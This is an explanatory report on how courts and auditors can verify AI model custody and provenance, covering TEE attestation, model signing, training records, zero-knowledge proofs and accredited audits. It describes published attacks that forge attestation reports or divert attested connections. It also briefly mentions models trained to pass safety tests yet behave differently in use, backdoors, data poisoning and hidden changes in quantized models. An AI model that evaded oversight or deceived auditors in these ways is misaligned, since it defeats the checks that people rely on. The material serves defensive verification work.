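Imran Siddique, an OPAQUE executive, ran the standard's public example for the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The broker released the key for an approved measurement and refused it for a modified one, but the example used synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, and it loaded no weights. All 91 checks in the public test suite passed, but they use made-up root certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. These results are evidence that the broker's rules work as written, but they don't test whether any hardware keeps weights secret. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds.

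The standard also requires the machine to renew its permission periodically, and to stop serving and erase the key if a renewal fails. Siddique cautions that the example code alone cannot guarantee the erasure. Approved software with an export function can still send the weights elsewhere.

The broker's records could help the court by showing that a machine with a certain measurement obtained the key to a certain set of weights before the refusal. Showing that this machine handled the policyholder's claim would require a separate record of each output.

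### What a measurement leaves out

The measurement may not cover the model. Server software usually starts first and loads the weights afterwards as data, so the measurement can be the same for versions 3 and 4 of the model. Developers can cover the weights by putting the hash of the approved version in a measured configuration file and having the boot program refuse anything else. They can also add the hash to a register while the machine is running. Intel provides registers for this, but AMD's SEV-SNP does not, according to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025).

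Gloria Z warns that two models that behave differently could share a hash if the scheme doesn't specify the order of the values, or if it hashes the weights before a later step changes them. Gloria Z also reports that the security firm Trail of Bits, which audited the design of WhatsApp's private AI service, treated settings outside the measurement as a major source of weaknesses. In the insurer's case, one such setting might be the standing instruction that tells the model how strictly to read a policy.

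A measurement also doesn't show whether the code is good. If the operating system has a flaw, an intruder may be able to change the program after it starts without changing the recorded measurement. Some companies run audits inside TEEs to judge the code itself, but this requires a separate statement of what the audit found.

The report covers only one virtual machine. Gloria Z points out that the same server can run a second virtual machine with a different model and no monitoring, and that neither can detect the other. A valid report for the approved model therefore does not show that the insurer sent every claim to that model.

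Finally, the report does not show where the machine is or who owns it. Rezabek and colleagues distinguish certifying what code is running from certifying where it runs. A chip in a guarded data centre and the same model of chip in a private workshop can produce equally valid reports. This limitation became much more important in 2025.

### Forged reports and diverted connections

Researchers have reported several weaknesses since autumn 2025:

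- Physical attacks published in September and October 2025, including TEE.fail, yielded signing keys from current chips and so allowed researchers to forge valid-looking reports, and SecurityWeek reported that stolen keys can also undermine Nvidia's GPU protection.
- Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes a flaw, made public in 2026, that let a malicious cloud provider forge AMD's reports without touching the hardware.
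- The researchers behind *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted the root signing secret of an older AMD server chip using software alone.
- In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported that an attacker can divert an attested connection to another machine, and that none of seven tested ways of tying the report to the connection prevented this.

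The chip makers do not promise that their products protect against physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice covering three recent generations of its Xeon server processors, leaves that position unchanged. AMD took the same view in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and planned no mitigations. The security writer Bruce Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to protect against.

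Schneier's objection is strong when the machine's owner is the suspect. If the insurer ran the model on a server in its own basement, a hardware report would now prove little, because the insurer could have had the time and privacy to extract the key. The makers' position is more reasonable for a large data centre, with guards, cameras and many employees who might notice tampering. There, the TEE still protects against administrators who control the server's software but cannot open the machine without being seen.

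### What has been fixed

There is still no general fix for the physical attacks, though partial measures exist. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, September 2026) explains that a general fix would require changes to the memory encryption built into the processor, and considers it unrealistic to wait for them. In a separate note, Intel (2025) says that an integrity setting on some newer Xeon processors gives additional protection against one type of attack. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* says that the company released firmware updates in December 2025 for another flaw that requires physical access, although AMD considered that flaw out of scope too.

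Updates help with software flaws because the report includes the firmware version, so a verifier can reject machines that have not installed the fix. AMD also ties each signing key to the firmware version, so an update produces a new key. This protects against a thief who has only the old key, but not against one who has the secret from which the chip derives all its keys, including the new one. In that case the maker can revoke the chip's certificates, but only after somebody discovers and reports the theft.

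The diversion problem looks easier to fix because it concerns the connection rather than the chip. Van Lare (2026) explains in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the affected designs produce the report before the session key exists, so they cannot tie the report to that key. One remedy is to attest after the two sides agree on the key. Van Lare prefers to attest before any session begins, give a secret only to machines that pass, and build the connection from that secret. Van Lare's employer, Anjuna, sells this second approach. The approach assumes that reports are genuine, so a machine with a forged report would also receive the secret.

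*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a client that holds back all protected data until it has verified a report for that connection, and discards the data if the check fails. The Internet Engineering Task Force has set up a working group, SEAT, to standardise attested connections. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who led the research on diversion, was among those who argued for creating the group. He says in a presentation that it is the organisation's first working group whose charter includes formal analysis, a mathematical check of the protocol (Sardar, 2026). A repair is under way, but companies that use the older designs have to change their own software.

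### Vouching for where the chip is

A chip's report cannot show who has physical control of the chip, so several schemes add a statement from someone who knows. Each chip has a unique number that appears in its report or certificates. A data-centre operator signs a statement that it has physical control of the chip with that number, and the verifier checks that the number in the statement matches the one in the chip's report or certificates.

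Intel's version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft dated July 2026, specifies it, and Intel has released free tools that create and check the endorsements. The cloud company or other owner, rather than Intel, signs them, so a relying party has to decide separately whether to accept that owner's key.

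| Scheme | Who vouches | Chips covered | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's key for cloud companies | A cloud company, with a key that AMD certifies | AMD | Smaller organisations probably cannot use it |
| Intel's ownership endorsement | The owner, or somebody who signs for the owner | Intel | No way to revoke a single statement |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through a separate security chip | Intel in the prototype | Slower, and the security chip can have flaws of its own |
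| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations that keep a joint register | Any with a unique chip number | Somebody has to verify each machine, in some cases by visiting it |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation, with its own root key | Intel, AMD and Arm | Arm tests used an emulator, not real hardware |

Intel's endorsements last five years by default. If a cloud company sells a server after two years, the endorsement could remain valid for another three while the server is in somebody else's building. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods and a factory reset whenever a machine changes hands, which gives the machine a new number that doesn't match the old endorsement.

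Sakurai's own scheme, TEE Anchor, lets the organisation revoke a statement as soon as it sells a machine or suspects tampering. The additional check took about five milliseconds in tests on Intel hardware. The scheme should also stop a forger who has stolen a key from some other chip, because the maker's certificate ties the key to that chip's number. Sakurai argues that the scheme would also make diversion mostly harmless, since an attacker could only redirect the connection to another well-guarded machine running the same software. That argument does not cover an organisation that guards its machines badly, or one that buys a chip whose key somebody has already stolen.

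All these schemes require some of the trust in the operator that remote attestation was supposed to remove. Rezabek and colleagues accept this, arguing that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own servers. The essay on physical integrity is more cautious, because a government can secretly order an operator to hand over data. A custody statement from the cloud provider is probably enough for the court if the insurer is under suspicion. But if the policyholder claims that the provider switched the models, the court would need a statement about the chip from someone else.

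## Signed claims about training data, training runs and model files

A developer can sign the model files, which a chip's attestation report often does not cover. A court's expert can then check that the files on a cloud provider's disk match the ones the developer released, regardless of who owns the machine.

### The finished file

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a signing format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). A model usually comes as a folder with weights, configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model reads. OpenSSF designed the format so that one signature covers the whole folder. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how the developer's tool hashes every file and lists the paths and hashes in a manifest. The tool then signs the manifest and stores the signature in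 a separate file. The user's tool recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest.

If the developer had signed each file separately, someone could combine version 4's weights with version 3's configuration, and every signature would still verify. The manifest prevents this by recording which files belong together. The Coalition for Secure AI adds that separate hashes let a computer process many files at once and let users check only the files they need.

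In the insurer's case, the expert might find the following (with the hashes shortened):

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the file on the provider's disk |
|---|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | 9c41… | 9c41… |
| tokenizer.json | 07be… | 07be… |
| config.json | e52a… | 31d8… |

Somebody has changed one number in the configuration file, the maximum length of text that the model accepts, so the model may now ignore the end of a long claim file. The weights are the developer's own, but the check fails because the configuration file's hash differs.

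The culprit could edit the manifest to show 31d8…, but the developer's signature would no longer verify. They could also sign the edited manifest with their own key, which the tool can catch only if the user specifies which signer to expect. In its instructions for Granite models, IBM gives the IBM address that must have signed and asks users to check that nobody has added, removed or modified a file. Added files matter because files in some model formats can run code when opened.

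Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, as a built-in step of its publishing process. Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification* distinguishes this signature from the checksums that Nvidia's software compares automatically after a download. A checksum detects a damaged file, but an intruder who controlled the catalog could replace both the file and its checksum. The intruder would need Nvidia's signing key to produce a valid signature for the new file.

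Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced the open-source tool that can check both IBM's and Nvidia's signatures. Sigstore is a service that issues short-lived signing certificates, so developers don't have to guard a key for years.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that developers sign a model as soon as training ends and again when they publish it, because an insider could alter it in between. It also advises users to verify the files just before loading them into memory, even if they already verified them after downloading them.

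### What a training record contains

A file signature doesn't show auditors how the developer made the model. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024), a joint project of the Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security, explains that a developer can train a model to do well on known safety tests and behave differently in use, and that nobody can reliably detect this from the weights. An auditor who knows all the training data has a better chance of noticing.

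A provenance statement records the ingredients and the result of a training run. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose six fields:

| Field | What it records | Example for the insurer's model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Names, versions or hashes of the datasets, and how the run sampled from them | The hash of a file of past insurance claims |
| Code | The training scripts and their exact version | The version number of the developer's fine-tuning script |
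| Software environment | The libraries and system image | The release of the machine-learning library |
| Settings | Learning rate, batch size, random seed and so on | Three passes over the data |
| Machine | The type of processor and its driver version | Eight GPUs of a named type |
| Run | Start and end times, and hashes of the log and the finished model | The hash 9c41… for the weights |

The last field connects the statement to the signed files. If the weights have the same hash in both, the expert knows the statement is about this model and not an earlier version.

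Developers can publish such a record as an AI bill of materials, a list of a model's components in a standard format such as CycloneDX or SPDX. Many already publish model cards, but *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) points out that people write these by hand and nobody can verify that they are complete or accurate.

An auditor cannot reliably test the record by repeating the training. Aguirre and Millet explain that identical code and data can produce different weights. One reason is rounding. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. Processors that split a large sum between them may add its parts in a different order each time, and training repeats such sums an enormous number of times. Repeating the run would also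 cost as much as the original, so somebody has to observe the training while it happens.

### Who observes the run

The developer is the easiest observer to arrange, because its own software writes and signs the record, and it can use any code on any machine. However, a relying party has to trust the developer that the record is accurate. Aguirre and Millet note that even honest developers have incentives to under-report how much training went into a model, or how many unplanned changes they made to get it working.

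Vandendriessche and colleagues, at Ghent University and the research centre imec, use a locked-down training platform to produce the signed claims. An engineer uploads a dataset, a base model and settings, but cannot run their own code there. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a bill of materials. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signature.

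On a computer with one consumer GPU, producing the signed record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds per job. Training took between 13 and 231 seconds, so the record added about 3% to the shortest job and 0.2% to the longest. The platform accepts only approved TensorFlow workflows for classification and regression, which excludes nearly everything that developers of large language models do. In this version, all its records depend on one signing key. Vandendriessche and colleagues call the platform a proof of concept and suggest that a government consumer agency could back such a platform. A platform that belongs to the developer would add little to the developer's own word.

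*LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses a TEE instead. The training program runs inside the TEE. It hashes the data, the model's design and the settings, trains the model, and hashes the result. The processor then signs a report that ties these hashes to the measurement of the training program. The relying party needs a list of approved programs and the claims it should accept from each. Otherwise a developer could write a program that trained on one dataset and reported the hash of another.

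The hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to the running time, and 0.01% or less in the four longer jobs. These figures exclude any slowdown from the TEE itself, because the comparison runs also ran inside one. The experiments used Intel's SGX on an ordinary processor, without a GPU. The largest model had 14.7 million parameters and took almost eleven hours to train, but a text model with only 2 million parameters took 59 hours. Duddu and colleagues planned to add GPU support.

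| Observer | Whom the relying party has to trust | Measured cost of the record | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | None reported | No experiment |
| A locked-down platform (AIBoMGen) | The platform's operator | Under 0.4 seconds per job | Jobs of up to four minutes |
| A TEE (Laminator) | The chip's maker, and whoever approved the training program | At most 0.32% of running time | Models of up to 14.7 million parameters |

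Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle at larger scale. At the speeds that Duddu and colleagues measured, hashing ten terabytes of training data would take 5 to 31 hours on one machine, which is little compared with weeks of training. A developer could also divide the work among many machines.

A bigger problem is that developers often own the machines they train on, so the physical attacks on TEEs are a concern here too. A developer who extracted a TEE's key could sign a record of a training run that never took place. A TEE in someone else's data centre gives better evidence. Aguirre and Millet's prototype, AICert, ran on GPUs in Microsoft's cloud and recorded the software and data with a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers. In 2024 it worked only for fine-tuning, and no third party had audited it.

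### Runs and data that the record misses

An accurate record of one training run does not show that there were no others. A developer might train a base model on data it had no right to use, upload that model to a trusted platform and fine-tune it on licensed data. The platform would sign an accurate record of the fine-tuning that listed the base model's hash as an input, but a reader could not trace the history further unless the base model had its own statement. A developer might also train twenty models and publish only the record of the one that did best on the auditor's test.

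Later fine-tuning is easier to detect if it changes the weights, because their hash changes too. But developers often leave the original weights unchanged and store the changes in an adapter, a small extra file that the server loads with them. The original weights then still match the developer's manifest, although the model could answer quite differently. The expert should therefore ask for a signed list of everything the server loaded, including adapters.

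A dataset's hash identifies the data but doesn't describe it. Vandendriessche and colleagues note that Stanford researchers found many images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public collection of images used to train image generators. A developer could have hashed that collection and signed the hash, and every check would have succeeded. Vandendriessche and colleagues' own platform rejects malformed files but would accept a well-formed dataset that somebody had poisoned with misleading examples.

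A program can measure some properties of a dataset and sign the result. One of Duddu and colleagues' programs reads the data inside the TEE and reports, for instance, the share of records about women, without showing anyone the records. This added 0.36% to 2.05% to the running time. The court could use such a program to learn how many of the past claims in the training data concerned water damage, if the labels were right.

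A licence is different, because one company can lawfully use a file that another cannot. To check whether a company's use is lawful, someone has to read the contracts and find out who owned the material.

### Linking the statements together

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, a proposal by Sharif (2026), joins the separate statements into a chain. There are up to five, and each later one contains the hash of the statement before it:

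- the training data
- the finished weights
- a compressed version of the weights, if the provider uses one
- the deployment on a particular server
- each output

An auditor starts from an output and works back to the data, checking every signature and hash on the way.

The statement about training data uses a Merkle tree. The developer hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one value, the root, remains. Sharif's sample statement covers 15 million documents. To prove that one of them belongs to the collection, the developer needs to supply at most 24 other hashes, because 2²⁴ is larger than 15 million. It does not have to reveal any other document.

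Proving that a document is absent is much harder. A novelist who suspects that a developer used their book would need to see all 15 million hashes. Even then, they would miss a copy with one changed comma, because its hash would be different.

Providers often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, a step called quantization, and the compressed file no longer matches the developer's manifest. In the proposal's optional statement about compression, whoever compresses the model signs the hashes of both versions and reports the size of the rounding errors in each layer. Unusually large errors in one layer could be a sign of tampering. Sharif cites research in which attackers succeeded 88.7% of the time in hiding harmful changes in compressed models that passed standard security checks.

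The chain makes the statements consistent with each other, which helps if a developer later tries to replace one of them, but it does not make them true. The statement about the weights refers to the one about the data because the developer put that hash there, and nothing in the format proves that the model was trained on that data. The sample data statement also has fields that list all documents as licensed and none as flagged for poisoning, but both are only the issuer's assertions. The screening field calls for particular caution because Sharif cites a finding that about 250 poisoned documents can compromise a language model of any size, which in a collection of 15 million is fewer than two in every 100,000.

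The proposal has no official standing. It is an individual draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Sharif, of the London company CyberSecAI, submitted it on 31 March 2026, with a stated expiry date of 2 October. The draft says to cite it only as work in progress.

### Refusing models whose claims do not check out

Signed statements offer protection only if the people installing a model check them. Tan and colleagues at the University of Glasgow propose a "promotion gate", a program that examines every model, dataset or software package before a company trains with it or deploys it.

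Besides the training record, the gate looks for a set of release claims. These give the model's name and hash, its file format, any code packaged with it, the results of security scans, a summary of basic tests, and the permissions it needs, such as network access. The gate checks the format, verifies any signatures and scans the files for malicious code. It then allows the model, blocks it, or quarantines it for a person to review, and records the reasons.

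Tan and colleagues give the example of a team that downloads a model from a public website. The model has no identified signer, and its format allows code to run when a program loads it. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. The supplier can then sign the model or repackage it in a safer format. If the company has a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing suspicious software, it can load the model there first. If the model starts unexpected programs or tries to contact another computer, the gate blocks it.

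If the insurer or its cloud provider had run such a gate, the court could see from the gate's records which claims were checked before the model went into service and which exceptions a manager approved.

The four-page position paper reports no experiments. Tan and colleagues plan to measure delays, false alarms, how often people grant exceptions, and coverage, meaning the share of steps in an attack at which at least one rule of the gate responds. Measuring coverage could make the gate look better than it is, since a rule may respond without stopping the attack. They acknowledge that the gate cannot reliably detect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a rare trigger sets off. How well the gate works will also depend on how many suppliers sign their models. Until most do, a strict gate would probably quarantine so many harmless models that staff would start approving quarantined models without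 checking them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs about training

In principle, a developer could replace the observer with a zero-knowledge proof, which would show mathematically that it trained the model as stated, without revealing the weights or the data. But these proofs take a long time to compute. Kaizen, a system from 2024, proves that each step of training followed the declared procedure. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen needs 882 seconds per step for an image model with about 10 million parameters. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would take 102 days to prove, and large language models are thousands of times bigger.

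Two newer systems avoid this cost by proving something narrower.

| System | What it proves | Model size | Time to create a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | A training step followed the declared procedure | 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds per step |
| ZKPROV (2025) | A change in the weights is tied to a signed description of a dataset | Up to 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter model | 0.8 to 1.5 seconds, or 122 seconds |
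| zkLLMPoT (October 2026) | Fixed weights reach a stated score on text chosen afterwards | 1.1 to 13 billion parameters | 41 to 131 seconds |

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, start with an authority, such as a hospital, that signs a description of its dataset, including the root of a hash tree over the records. The provider fine-tunes a model on the data. For each layer j, it subtracts the old weights from the new ones and combines the difference with a list of pseudorandom numbers v:

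ΔWⱼ = Wⱼ − W₀ⱼ

Bⱼ = ⟨ΔWⱼ, vⱼ⟩

The brackets mean that the provider multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. It derives v from its commitments to the signed description. It also publishes commitments to ΔW and B so that it cannot change these two values later. The proof shows that the authority's signature is genuine and that the provider did both calculations correctly.

Namazi and colleagues say this guarantees that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the authorised data. Neither equation includes the records, so they do not support such a strong conclusion. A provider could fine-tune on other data, calculate B from the resulting weights and attach the hospital's genuine signature, and the proof would still verify. The paper's formal definition of a forgery covers only descriptions that the authority never signed. Namazi and colleagues do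 leave the proof of correct training to systems such as Kaizen, and they assume that the authority is honest.

The proving times reported for ZKPROV are also hard to interpret. For Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on 800 medical examples, the paper reports three proving times, from 0.84 to 1.45 seconds, for 8 to 32 layers. It reports the same three figures for one, two and three datasets, in a test that covered only about 800,000 parameters per dataset. A comparison with other systems lists 122 seconds for ZKPROV without explaining the difference.

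Liang and colleagues leave out the training run altogether and prove how well the finished model performs. The order of the steps is important:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, written L, and the range of acceptable scores.
2. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights θ, which fixes them without revealing them.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test text S.
4. The developer calculates the score v = L(f(θ, S)), where f is the model's computation, and proves that it did so correctly.

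The developer has to fix the weights before the test, so it cannot tune the model to it. The test usually measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which extra training on biomedical text lowered this error on similar text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor could look for a gap of that size to check whether a model advertised as specialised in insurance claims predicts such text better than its base model.

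The proving times are for a text of 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. The commitment takes another 138 to 206 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and about half an hour at 13 billion, but the developer can reuse it for later audits. Liang and colleagues timed the parts of the computation separately on made-up numbers, estimated some of the times from measurements at other sizes, and added them up, so a complete proof for a real model could well take longer.

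They caution that the certificate covers one stated measure on text the auditor chose, and does not guarantee a model's safety, provenance or fitness for a particular use. A developer that trained its model on stolen claim files could pass the test as easily as one that paid for them.

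## Accredited auditors as signers

A court can check a hash to find out which files a developer released, but it has to rely on someone else's judgement about whether the model was fit to assess water damage. Accreditation helps the court decide whose judgement to accept. It is formal recognition by an authorised body that an auditor is competent and independent enough to issue certificates.

An auditor's authority comes through a chain similar to a chain of cryptographic keys. A law or standard sets the requirements, an accreditation body confirms that the auditor can assess whether they are met, and the auditor examines a company or product and issues a certificate. Any link can lapse, and each covers only certain kinds of work. An auditor accredited for face-recognition systems, for example, has no special standing on insurance claims. These links, however, are decisions that people record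 in letters and public registers, so a valid signature from the auditor's key does not show that those decisions were ever made.

### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, and for some of these an outside auditor, called a notified body, has to confirm that the system meets them. The amended law, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the changes marked, sets out how an auditor gets this status:

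1. The firm applies to the notifying authority in its own country, with a certificate from the national accreditation body if it has one.
2. The authority checks the firm's independence, expertise, security and liability insurance, then notifies the European Commission and the other member states.
3. They have two weeks to object, or two months if the firm has no accreditation certificate.
4. If nobody objects, the firm may begin work. The Commission gives it a number and lists it publicly with the activities it may perform.

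The auditors are mostly private firms. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for Germany's accreditation body, explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that each country has only one such body and that it is a non-profit public authority.

Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*, a page by the German telecoms regulator, gives 2 August 2025 as the date when the rules for notified bodies took effect. Demand for their work will come later, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, amended the AI Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as biometrics and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. European standards bodies missed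 two deadlines for the technical standards, and by October 2026 only one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management.

DEKRA's *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI* (2026) announced in March that the Dutch accreditation body had accredited the company for biometric AI systems, which DEKRA describes as a first under the Act. Accreditation supports a firm's application to become a notified body but does not make it one. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects that designation may not begin until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to approve the auditors and have them assess every medical device that needs it. Firms already notified under older product laws have until 28 January 2028 to apply.

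None of this would help the policyholder much. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes insurance only for risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover. Even for those uses, developers check their own systems, without a notified body, under a procedure called internal control. Among the listed uses, only biometrics can require a notified body, and only if the developer has not fully applied the harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them.

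### Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for how organisations manage AI. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) describes it as requiring policies, roles, risk controls and continual improvement for the AI that an organisation builds, buys or deploys. Auditors who certify companies against it must meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for AI and was published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025).

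This chain is already in use. BSI (2026), a British certifier, announced in March that it held accreditation from the American, British and Dutch accreditation bodies. Canada's accreditation body approved its first certifier, MHM Advisory, while ISO/IEC 42006 was still a draft, and later began moving the firm to the final text. The American body, ANAB, also lists ISO/IEC 42006 among its requirements in *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*.

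The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which was at the top of the chain, ceased operations on 1 January 2026. Accreditation bodies had used it to recognise each other's work across borders. Its old website now directs visitors to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated. A court that checks a certificate from 2025 may therefore have to look up an organisation that no longer operates.

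Firms without accreditation can also sell certificates. In Sartoretto's article, Jose Costa of MHM Advisory warns about cheap offers from such firms, because nobody has independently checked their competence or impartiality. Costa's firm competes with them, but the warning is sound, since accredited and unaccredited certificates may cite the same standard and carry equally valid signatures.

The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, NABCB, reproduces many of the requirements for certifiers. Every member of an audit team must know about AI, management systems and auditing, but technical knowledge of the client's field can be spread across the team. The certifier may not advise a client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not carry out the client's internal audits.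 It must visit the client at least once a year and renew the certification every three years.

| | EU AI Act | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the requirements | A regulation | A voluntary standard |
| Who approves the auditor | A notifying authority, usually with help from an accreditation body | An accreditation body |
| What the auditor examines | An AI system and the developer's quality management | An organisation's management of AI |
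| Longest validity | Four years for listed uses, five for AI in regulated products | Normally three years |
| State in late 2026 | Rules for auditors apply, but duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 | Several countries have accredited certifiers |

### Certifying a company or a model

If the developer in the insurer's case had held an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on the day of the refusal, the court would know that a competent firm had examined how the developer manages AI. The certificate would not show whether anyone had tested version 4 of the model, or any other version, on water-damage claims.

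The NABCB checklist includes rules to prevent this confusion. The certificate must state that it gives no permission to label products or services, and the certifier's mark may not appear where readers could take it as approval of a product. The audit may also involve little direct examination of the model, because clients may declare source code and raw data off limits before it starts. The certifier then decides whether it can still audit adequately, and must refuse to start if it can't.

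One practical advantage of a company certificate is that it remains valid when the developer updates its model. An auditor's certificate for the model with hash 4be1… no longer describes the product once the developer changes a single weight. A developer that updates its model every month would need twelve audits a year, or customers would have to accept results for an older version.

The AI Act has an intermediate solution. A developer must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether to reassess the system or issue a supplement to the certificate. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment do not require a new assessment. This seems sensible, but a relying party then needs the supplements and the list of planned changes as well as the certificate.

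Canada's accreditation body tried both kinds of assessment in a pilot before ISO/IEC 42001 came out. According to Sartoretto, the body concluded that the standard is deliberately general and that riskier uses need an additional scheme with testable criteria. For insurance claims, such a scheme could cap the share of valid claims that a model may wrongly reject.

### What an audit statement has to contain

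An audit statement is usable only if the court can tell from it what the auditor examined and how. A statement about the insurer's model might contain the following:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 3, with hash 4be1… |
| System around the model | Hashes of the standing instructions, adapters and settings, and a list of the tools the model can use |
| Access | The auditor had the weights and the training record, but not the training data |
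| Tests | 500 valid water-damage claims that the developer had not seen, with the hash of the test set |
| Findings | The model recommended refusing none of them |
| Dates | Tests on 3 March, signature on 10 March |
| Expiry | After one year, or on any change to the model or the system around it |
| Grounds for withdrawal | An error in the tests, undisclosed changes or loss of accreditation, with the address of a list of withdrawn statements |
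| Auditor's standing | The accreditation body, the scope of the accreditation, and who paid for the audit |

The access field shows how far the auditor could verify the hash. If the auditor only sent questions to the developer's server, the developer chose which model answered, so the hash the auditor signed is only the developer's claim. An auditor with the weights could compute the hash directly. Running the audit in sealed hardware can also tie the result to a particular file.

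The number of tests is important even when the model makes no mistakes. If the model wrongly refuses a share r of valid claims, the chance that it refuses none of 500 is

(1 − r)^500.

This probability falls to 5% when r is about 0.6%. The auditor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the model wrongly refuses fewer than 0.6% of valid claims. For an insurer that receives 100,000 valid claims a year, that could still mean nearly 600 wrongful refusals. With only 50 test claims, the limit would be about 6%. The calculation assumes that the auditor drew the test claims at random from the kind that the insurer receives, so the court may want to see the test set.

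An EU certificate has some of these fields. It must give the developer's name and address, the conclusions, any conditions on its validity, and the data needed to identify the system. A hash would identify the system well, but the law does not specifically require one. The notified body can get full access to the training and test data where relevant. It can get the trained model and its parameters only if it needs them for the assessment, has tried other reasonable methods without success, and gives reasons for its request. In many cases, it may therefore never hold the weights.

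An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives the client's name and sites, the scope, the dates, a unique code and the version of the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the client has chosen. The certificate does not have to identify any model.

Neither chain requires results that software can check. ISO/IEC 42006 requires an authorised person's signature but, in the clauses that NABCB reproduces, does not require it to be digital. The AI Act requires developers to upload "a scanned copy" of any notified body's certificate to an EU database. However, the Act allows the developer's own declaration of compliance to be machine-readable or electronically signed.

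An auditor could go beyond these rules by putting the fields above in a structured file, adding the model's hash and sealing the file through a provider on the EU's trusted lists. Those lists do not cover an auditor's competence, so the court's software would also need a machine-readable accreditation record with the scope and dates. The Commission's list of notified bodies could supply much of this for the EU chain, because it will contain each body's number and permitted activities.

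### Audits of frontier developers

Both chains developed slowly, and neither focuses on the companies that develop the most capable models. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, lead author of the 2020 report on verifiable claims and a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits of these companies. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) describes the aim as stopping AI companies from grading their own homework. The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls the institute a think tank that aims to make such audits effective and universal.

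*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper with contributors from dozens of organisations, is the main proposal for this approach. It defines a frontier audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, plus an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The audit should cover the whole organisation, including models used only internally, information security and how the company makes safety decisions, none of which a customer would see by testing the public product.

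*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1, an audit of limited duration, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Higher levels give more confidence in the findings, and the paper recommends AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI generally. Stating the level in a signed statement could be useful because a relying party cannot judge from the word "audited" alone how thorough the audit was. The levels are still a proposal, and a relying party would also need to know who had approved the auditor to work at the stated level.

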